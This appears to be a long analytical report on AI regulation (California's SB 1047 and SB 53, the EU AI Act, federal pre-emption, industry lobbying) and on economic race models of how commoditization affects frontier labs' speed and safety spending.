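A rule on models requires developers to take certain steps before training or releasing a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. It usually applies to models above some threshold, often the amount of computing used in training, regardless of how customers later use them. A rule on uses applies to whoever deploys a model for a particular purpose. If a bank uses an open model to decide who gets a loan, a rule on uses might require the bank to check its decisions for bias but require nothing of the developer.

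An open developer has to do all its safety work before release, because it cannot monitor, update or recall the copies, whereas a closed lab can do some of that work afterward. If the law also holds open developers responsible for altered versions, they have to anticipate what thousands of strangers might do to the weights.

The closed lab can also add the cost of compliance to its prices, whereas Meta would have to recover most of it from advertising.

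Many application companies have reason to oppose rules on models, even though such rules would leave the testing to their suppliers. These companies rely on cheap open models and would lose if developers stopped releasing them.

### What would California's SB 1047 have required?

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced one of the most detailed proposals for regulating AI models. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if the computing cost more than $100 million.

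Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that also covered altered versions of the model. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

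The bill also required cloud companies to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the maximum penalties were $50 million and $150 million, on top of any damages. Developers could not waive this liability or pass it to users by contract, so a licence like Z.ai's, which disclaims the developer's liability, would have given little protection.

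### What did the opponents object to?

Meta told Wiener in June 2024 that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers have no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, and asked how an open developer could carry out a shutdown. It wanted lawmakers to regulate risky applications instead of model development.

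The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would reach start-ups because many of them had raised well over $100 million. This argument was weak, since a company that raises $100 million may not spend that much on training one model. Andreessen Horowitz had a better complaint about an earlier draft, which made company officers certify the risks of their models under penalty of perjury. It expected lawyers to make the officers list every conceivable danger, as companies already do in a share prospectus. It also argued that American technology regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers. That is largely true of software, but companies have to test medicines before they can sell them.

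Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that publish or host open software and models, compared a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The analogy is fair about how little control developers have over users, but it understates the harm at issue, because the bill was about mass casualties and damage on the order of $500 million. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

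Opponents also said the bill would concentrate the industry. The Nation (2024) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", and that academic research on large models would die too. The magazine accused some prominent critics of misleading the public about the bill. A California State Assembly committee countered in its analysis that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million, and that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

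Some of the doubts came from people who don't sell models. Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the standards and tests the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped".

### How far did the amendments answer them?

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. In the table below, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on new data.

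| Objection | Raised by | In the bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot shut down copies they don't control | AI Alliance, Andreessen Horowitz | Shutdown duty covers only models the developer controls |
| People who make small changes would have a developer's duties | Andreessen Horowitz | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on fine-tuning |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety is too vague | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
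| Officers could face perjury charges | Andreessen Horowitz | No perjury penalty |
| A new agency would have too much freedom to change the thresholds | Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | No new agency; an existing one adjusts the computing thresholds but not the dollar ones |
| Developers would answer for what others do with altered copies | AI Alliance | Only if the original model caused or materially enabled the harm |

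The last objection was the hardest to settle. Consumer Watchdog noted that if someone spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, responsibility would stay with the original model's developer. Suppose Meta released a covered model and a stranger spent $50,000 removing its safeguards. The stranger would have had no duties under the bill, though other laws would still apply. Meta would have had to show that it took reasonable care against such changes. Since it could not prevent them, it would have had to test the model without its safeguards and keep the weights private if the results were alarming.

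Opponents thought no amendment could fix this. After the changes, a coalition led by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, complained to the governor in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". But release is the last point at which an open developer can prevent harm, so a rule that applies there is harder on the developer and more useful to everyone else. Meta has accepted this. eWeek notes that the company declined to publish Muse Spark's weights earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns. The disagreement is over whether the law should force developers to judge whether a model is safe to release.

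### Why did the governor veto the bill?

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, largely because it regulated models rather than their uses. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He also warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones.

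Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce restrictions on how people use an unsafe system once it has been built. He is mostly right about open weights, which people can run in private. Rules on uses work better against organisations that a regulator can find, such as banks and hospitals.

Newsom's point about small models becomes stronger as AI gets cheaper. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* had argued that a company above the cost threshold would be regulated, while a rival that trained a similar model for less six months later would not. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold annual drop in the cost of running open models to better algorithms. If better algorithms cut training costs at the same rate, a model that cost $150 million to train would cost about $87 million six months later. Distillation could reduce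 the cost of the copy further.

A cost threshold can therefore favour the followers who turn models into commodities over the leader they copy. This is a good reason to base rules on what a model can do, but not to regulate only its uses, since a cheap copy can be as dangerous as the original.

### What have the states passed since?

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* attributes Anthropic's and Meta's support to the bill's focus on transparency instead of liability.

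Meta had little to lose from SB 53, because it already published a safety framework and the law does not require it to control modified copies of its models. The law's main duties also do not apply to a company as small as Z.ai.

Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following the European code of practice or a federal safety agreement. That would have spared OpenAI a separate set of duties in California but would not have helped a company that had signed neither.

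SB 813, a California bill from 2025, offered developers some protection in lawsuits over harm if they had their models tested and certified. Private bodies approved by the state would set the standards and issue the certificates. The developer of an open model could get a certificate for the version it released, but it is much less clear how much protection that certificate should give after someone has altered the model.

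WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic publicly opposed the bill. Both companies sell access to closed models, so open weights can't explain their disagreement.

The argument about altered copies of models came up again over New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, the AI Alliance objected that the bill made developers liable for "downstream uses they cannot control" and relied on outdated computing thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version much closer to California's SB 53 that December.

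A 2026 dispute in California shows how a rule can cause trouble for open developers without being aimed at them. Proposed changes to the state's AI Transparency Act would require developers to revoke a user's licence if the user failed to meet certain obligations. A closed lab can comply by cancelling the user's account, but open-source licences are designed to be permanent and irrevocable. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs therefore asked for amendments.

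### How does Europe treat open models?

The EU AI Act regulates both models and their uses. Companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring have duties whichever model they choose, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Developers of open models don't have to give regulators and downstream companies some of the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

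This exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, even if the weights are free. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the largest Llama 3.1 model used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, over three times the European threshold. Llama's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the European Commission doesn't accept licences with such conditions as open source.

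The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally hold someone who modifies a model responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This excludes almost everyone who removes safeguards from a downloaded model, because doing so takes very little compute. As in California, the threshold protects hobbyists and small companies but leaves only the original developer to consider dangerous changes in advance.

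Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary AI code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance in its own way.

### Why do these firms want Washington to overrule the states?

Developers of open models have a particular reason to want federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. A company can offer a closed model in Texas and withhold it in California, but once it publishes a model's weights, people in every state can download them, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country.

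Closed labs also dislike having to follow different AI laws in different states. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state rules. That May the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had opposed it as too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws.

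Critics of pre-emption argue that if Congress cancelled state laws without replacing them, there would be no rules left. That was a fair criticism of the ten-year ban, which contained no national safety standard, but it would be less fair if a federal law had tests as strong as those it replaced.

The companies and their investors also prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not necessarily reflect OpenAI's policy.

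Meta concentrated on state elections, where the same amount of money has more influence. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set aside $65 million for committees supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Meta takes in $65 million in a little over two hours. If it values a two-month lead as highly as Zuckerberg says, spending that $65 million would be worthwhile even for a small chance of preventing one law that would delay its models.

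### What does Zuckerberg want from the government?

In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg asks for close collaboration between labs and the government instead of what he calls a "rigid process and review timeline". Under his plan, labs would lend the government engineers and unfinished models, which Meta says should avoid delaying public access to new models. The plan would give officials information earlier than SB 1047 would have, but no power to stop a release.

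He also proposes that labs help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but this would work least well for the open releases he wants to encourage.

Most of his other requests would lower Meta's costs or raise those of its rivals. He wants data centres and power plants to be built faster, and fewer restrictions on training data and distillation. He also supports continued export controls on advanced chips, which make it more expensive for Chinese developers to compete with Meta's open models. This is consistent with his opposition to restricting the Chinese models themselves, because advanced chips are far harder to copy than model weights.

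He does accept some oversight, and would like an industry-wide version of the arrangement that lets Meta's board approve its release criteria. But the industry would still be writing its own rules. eWeek reports that Anthropic wants stronger safety testing for more capable open models but does not support banning them.

### Does a firm's business predict which rules it opposes?

Commercial expectations don't fully explain which rules firms lobby against. If they did, Meta would oppose rules on models, and labs hoping for a decisive prize would accept them.

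| Company | How it releases models | SB 1047 in 2024 | EU code in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Best models closed | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Mostly open at the time | Opposed | Refused |
| Mistral | Many open | – | Signed |
| xAI | Some open | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Signed only the safety chapter |

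Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Microsoft and Google, like Meta, sent California lawmakers long letters about SB 1047. OpenAI had also argued for regulating uses before then. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

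Mistral publishes weights, as Meta does, but it signed the European code and Meta didn't. Mistral is French and has many European business customers, whom its signature may reassure, while Meta has fought European regulators for years over its advertising. Publishing weights makes rules on models more burdensome, but a company that does so can still accept them.

A firm's business predicts its particular complaints better than its overall position. The AI Alliance objected to the bill's rules on shutdowns and altered copies of models. OpenAI argued for federal action and did not criticise any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Wiener's reply. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, worried about the bill's effect on them.

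Anthropic's support also suits its business, because stronger tests for open models would slow competitors that undercut its prices. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. SB 53 doesn't fit that accusation well, because its main duties apply to Anthropic but not to most of the small companies that compete with it on price.

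## What do race models predict when being first is worth less?

If every lab would rather move slowly but none dares to do so alone, each gains from a rule that slows them all, so a lab can support regulation without wanting to hurt its cheaper competitors. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this situation. Most assume that whoever builds advanced AI first gains a great deal, but some let the size of that gain vary, which shows how the race changes when being first is worth less. Commoditization may also bring in more competitors, which makes the race more dangerous in most of these models.

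### How much safety will a racing team give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple early model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team gets a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

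A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 – e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it can also stand for what a firm loses by coming second. Losing the race is as bad as a disaster if e is 1, while a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of n equal teams wins one time in n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

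In this version of the model, the number of teams and the loss from coming second affect safety only through their product, so halving the loss while doubling the number of teams leaves safety unchanged. Commoditization therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces the loss by a larger factor than it increases the number of teams.

The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 1. At that value, abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

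| Teams | Loss from coming second (e) | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about one another. When they know everything, the leading team only has to take enough risk that the second team doesn't think it worthwhile to catch up. The leader's safety is then Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in skill and e is the loss from coming second. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2. If commoditization halves both Δ and e, its safety is still 0.2. Today's labs are closer to knowing everything about one another than to knowing nothing, because public benchmarks show roughly where each of them stands.

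Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### Why race for something that will probably do harm?

In that model, safety only slows a firm down. In practice, it also takes chips and researchers that could make the firm's models more capable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more competing firms, which they call fragmentation, more of it goes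 to speed and less to safety.

They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, each expects to gain if someone achieves AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

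In a simple example, two firms each have an even chance of winning. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a disaster costs each firm 200. If the chance of disaster is 50% whoever wins, racing is worth −75 to each firm, and both would prefer that nobody raced. But a firm that quits while its rival continues can expect −100, so it stays in. If commoditization cut the prize from 100 to 20, the advantage of staying in would fall from 25 to 5, and a firm with research costs of 10 would quit. A smaller prize can therefore make a firm quit when the danger does not, because the firm faces the danger whether or not it races.

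*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to when firms move. A catastrophe would harm the first and second firms equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. The remaining pressure to move comes from each firm's fear that the other will move first. This fear should weaken if second place becomes more attractive.

The critical number of firms also matters for policies that limit computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number. When there are fewer firms than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

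Polborn had reached a different conclusion in an earlier model, which shows that extra firms don't always increase the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which nobody survives. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make players less reckless. A plausible reason is that each player in a larger field has a smaller chance of winning the prize but just as much to lose.

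Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy a risky technology. An advantage from being first can make them deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike. Commoditization may therefore not stop firms from rushing out models if the first to launch keeps some customers. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's launch while the rival takes the risk.

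### When can two firms slow down together?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

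A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are equal.

- Below (1 – g)(α – β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown from that point.
- Between (1 – g)(α – β) and (1 – g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are possible outcomes.
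- Above (1 – g)α, keeping pace is still possible, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

Commoditization could lower α, since a better model would add less profit, or raise β, since a rival's progress would take away more of it. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.3 leads to a race. If β rises to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls to 0.1, and the same hazard allows the firms to slow down together. When both improve equally, competition now passes most of the benefit to customers, so the firms give up little by going slowly. But a race is still possible, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

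Slowing down together is harder when firms can hide what they have built. The longer a firm can keep a new model secret, the larger the lead it can gain before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want more transparency about internal models, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually increases the danger. They differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so information helps them trust each other. Short product cycles may help a little, because frequent releases reveal what a lab can do.

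### How does Gan's racing condition work?

The model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is the most useful for studying commoditization because it has separate terms for the size of the prize, the advantage of arriving early and the number of labs. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and that share stays fixed throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

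In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe if labs put 50% into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more powerful model arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. With Gan's main numbers, the extra learning matters more.

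When all labs race at the same speed, that speed satisfies this condition:

V = Nr + κ(N – 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

| Symbol | Meaning | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| V | How much hazard another month of delay would remove | 8.25% at 50% research |
| N | Number of frontier labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, the value a lab loses by receiving its payoff a month later | 0.25% |
| κ (kappa) | How strongly arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize | 7.5% a month |
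| Π (capital pi) | The prize for the lab that wins commercial leadership | 3B |
| B | What each lab is worth even if it doesn't win | The unit for measuring Π |
| π (small pi) | The prize as a share of the combined value of all the labs | 0.5 |

Hazard here means the total risk accumulated over the whole takeoff. If the total is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 – e^(–H), so a total of 1.39 gives a 75% chance. A V of 8.25% means another month of delay would lower the total by 0.0825.

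The condition comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. It gains r because it gets its payoff sooner, and κ(N – 1)π/N because it takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. It loses V/N from the extra danger, because its own research causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard. Setting r + κ(N – 1)π/N equal to V/N and multiplying by N gives the formula.

The right-hand side is a hurdle, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would remove at least that much hazard. A higher hurdle therefore means a faster race. If the labs chose one speed for everyone, their hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%, because they would count all the danger they cause and none of them could get ahead.

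The term κ captures commoditization most directly. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is 7.5%, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. A four-month lead, about the average gap between closed and open models, raises the chance to only 40%. Gan notes that arriving early might not settle who leads, partly because customers can switch to a later model. Firms that expect commoditization should therefore act as if κ is low.

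### What if the prize shrinks while the field grows?

With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. If commoditization halves the advantage of arriving early, κ falls from 7.5% to 3.75%. The hurdle then drops to 0.75% + 3.75% = 4.5%, and the labs slow down.

If the number of labs also grows from three to five, each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. The prize's share of total value, π, falls to 3/(3 + 5), or 0.375. The hurdle is then 5 × 0.25% + 3.75% × 4 × 0.375, or about 6.9%. Gan does not report this result, which is calculated from the paper's formula. Commoditization slows the race by making it less rewarding to be first, but it also speeds the race up by adding rivals. In this example, the extra rivals undo almost two-thirds of the reduction in the hurdle.

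The next table shows how these hurdles affect the race. The results for five labs with κ halved are estimates. They are based on Gan's sensitivity test, in which a hurdle of about 6.8% corresponds to 25% research.

| Case | Hurdle, per month | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
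| Five labs, κ halved | 6.9% | About 25% | About 22 months | About 66% |
| Three labs, κ halved | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no advantage from arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If κ stays at 7.5%, going from three labs to five raises the hurdle to 12.5%. κ would have to fall by about 38% to cancel that increase. Modest commoditization could therefore make the race faster if it also brought two more labs to the frontier.

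The calculation may even be too favourable to commoditization, because it assumes that each lab's value apart from the prize stays at B when more labs share the market. If five labs instead split the 3B that three labs had in total, π would stay at 0.5. With κ halved, the hurdle would then be 1.25% + 3.75% × 4 × 0.5, or 8.75%, slightly above where it started.

Another assumption has the opposite effect. Gan treats the industry's total hazard at a given speed as the same however many labs there are, so an extra lab reduces every lab's share of the danger. He also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount. There, the hurdle for five labs with κ halved is about 4.1%, below the 4.5% for three, so the extra rivals slow each lab slightly. But there would be five dangerous projects instead of three, and interpolating between Gan's published results gives a chance of catastrophe of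 roughly 60%, still well above 49%. The extra labs make the outcome more dangerous in both versions, but they make each lab race faster only in the main one.

It also matters how commoditization comes about. Neither a hosting company that rents out an open model nor a developer that copies the leaders a few months later adds a lab to the race. They may lower κ without raising N, which makes the case of three labs with κ halved more realistic. Meta is different because it is trying to build superintelligence while also helping to make ordinary models cheap.

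For the same reason, low prices for today's models don't prove that κ is low. In Gan's model, the prize goes to a winner at the end of the takeoff, not to the firm that sells the best coding assistant this year. A firm might expect today's models to become interchangeable but fear, as Meta seems to, that a later one will not. It would then race as if κ were high, even if it charged very little per token.

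In Gan's results, removing the advantage of arriving early closes more of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when the takeoff is more dangerous. It closes 91% of the gap when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 69% when that chance is 25%. Labs also ignore most of the danger they impose on one another, and removing the advantage would close less of the gap if that were corrected first. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the advantage of arriving early accounts for 65% of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44% in the less dangerous one.

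### Would publishing everything end the race?

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. They would share one frontier, so no lab could gain a head start by doing more research. Each lab's research would also bring forward the arrival date and increase the danger for all the labs. A lab would therefore weigh the whole increase in danger against its own gain from an earlier payoff, and would accept delay until V fell to r.

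Publication does more than remove the advantage of arriving early. When three labs run separate projects and κ is zero, they still have a hurdle of 0.75%, because each counts only a third of the danger from its own research. Publication lowers the hurdle to 0.25%.

Real releases fall short of this. Meta, for example, released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until it does, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign labs, which Gan leaves out of this analysis.

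Publishing a model's weights is also different from publishing findings, because the weights don't show how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. A lab could publish the weights of every model it sells and still keep most of what it needs to build the next one.

Even perfect publication might not slow research as much as the model predicts. Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances according to the labs' average effort, so five labs that pool their findings move no faster than a single lab making their average effort. In practice, the five labs could avoid repeating one another's experiments and might well progress faster. The model also covers loss of control over AI but not misuse by outsiders. Publishing a powerful system could reduce the pressure to race but still give criminals a dangerous tool.

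### Why might racing firms want a common rule?

A lab that slows down alone gives up some of its chance at the prize and removes little of the danger. Gan calculates that if one of three labs cut its capability research to the level a common rule would set, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule bound all three. A voluntary agreement on speed would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

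According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down. In Gan's model, however, when N labs start at equal speeds and one slows slightly, the others also slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N – 2) times B. That threshold is 3B with three labs and 15B with five. If the prize is worth less, the other labs speed up slightly. If commoditization shrinks the prize and adds labs, it could therefore make one lab's restraint less effective, even if it slows the race overall.

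Racing firms may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026, other leaders of American AI companies soon supported him. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that concern for the public need not be the only motive for such calls, because common limits reduce the pressure on firms to sacrifice safety to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics suspect government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

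A firm can have both motives, but they give it reasons to support different rules. A firm that wants relief from the race should accept a limit that slows it as much as its rivals, while one that mainly wants protection will prefer requirements that fall on cheaper followers. Anthropic has supported rules of the first kind, such as SB 53, and of the second, such as stronger tests for open models.

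Firms that expect commoditization should also see a weaker case for a common rule, because they expect little reward for being first and so have less need of a law to hold back their rivals. In Gan's three-lab example, such a rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The reduction shrinks to 43 points when κ is halved, and to 6 points when there is no advantage from arriving early.

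In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but no limit on speed. Gan finds that if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Adding a common speed limit would lower that chance to 4%. An agreement on speed might breach competition law, though, and each lab would need a way to check that the others were complying.

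### How far can one trust these predictions?

Gan's numbers are illustrative. He chose κ so that three labs would put half their computing into capability research, and did not measure how much a head start is worth to a lab. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. Even the direction depends on V rising with the share of computing that labs put into research. Otherwise, a higher hurdle needn't mean a faster race. If the takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50% research. With a nine-month takeoff, V peaks at 16% research and then falls, so a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it could.

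Each lab also chooses its speed only once, so none can panic when it falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, suggests that real managers might. They would have more occasions to panic in a market with many close rivals, because the lead changes hands often.

Customers bring in no money in Gan's model, so a lab free to choose would move all the computing that serves them into safety research. Gan therefore fixes safety effort, which means a lab in the model can't respond to competition by cutting its testing. Real labs need revenue from customers to pay for chips and staff.

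Because Gan's model leaves out customer revenue, it also leaves out price competition, which economists study with other models. A lab in Gan's model never has to cut its prices, worry about losing customers to a cheaper rival or find the money for a safety team. A small developer such as Z.ai faces all three problems long before anyone wins a prize.

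## Does price competition reward or punish spending on safety?

A company choosing between Z.ai's model and a rival's can compare their prices and coding scores in minutes, but it can't easily tell how long each developer spent looking for dangerous behaviour before release. A developer that skipped most of that work could charge less and look just as good. Economists studied this problem long before AI, because it arises wherever buyers pay for quality they can't check in advance.

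### Why does hidden quality need a profit margin?

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that when no court will enforce a seller's promises, the prospect of future sales keeps it honest. A seller that skimps on quality saves money but loses its customers when they find out, so it stays honest only if those customers are worth keeping. In a perfectly competitive market they aren't, because the price only just covers the cost. Every firm would then cheat, and buyers, expecting this, would pay for no more than the minimum quality they could check. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise found that high-quality goods must sell for more than they cost, or sellers will profit by cutting quality until buyers notice.

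A simplified version of the argument shows how large the margin has to be. Suppose an honest seller earns a margin of m on each dollar of sales per period, and skimping would save it a further s. Buyers discover the skimping after T periods and leave for good. At an interest rate of r per period, the savings are worth s(1 – (1 + r)^(–T))/r today, and the margins lost after discovery are worth m(1 + r)^(–T)/r. Honesty pays if the lost margins are worth at least as much as the savings, which simplifies to:

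m ≥ s((1 + r)^T – 1)

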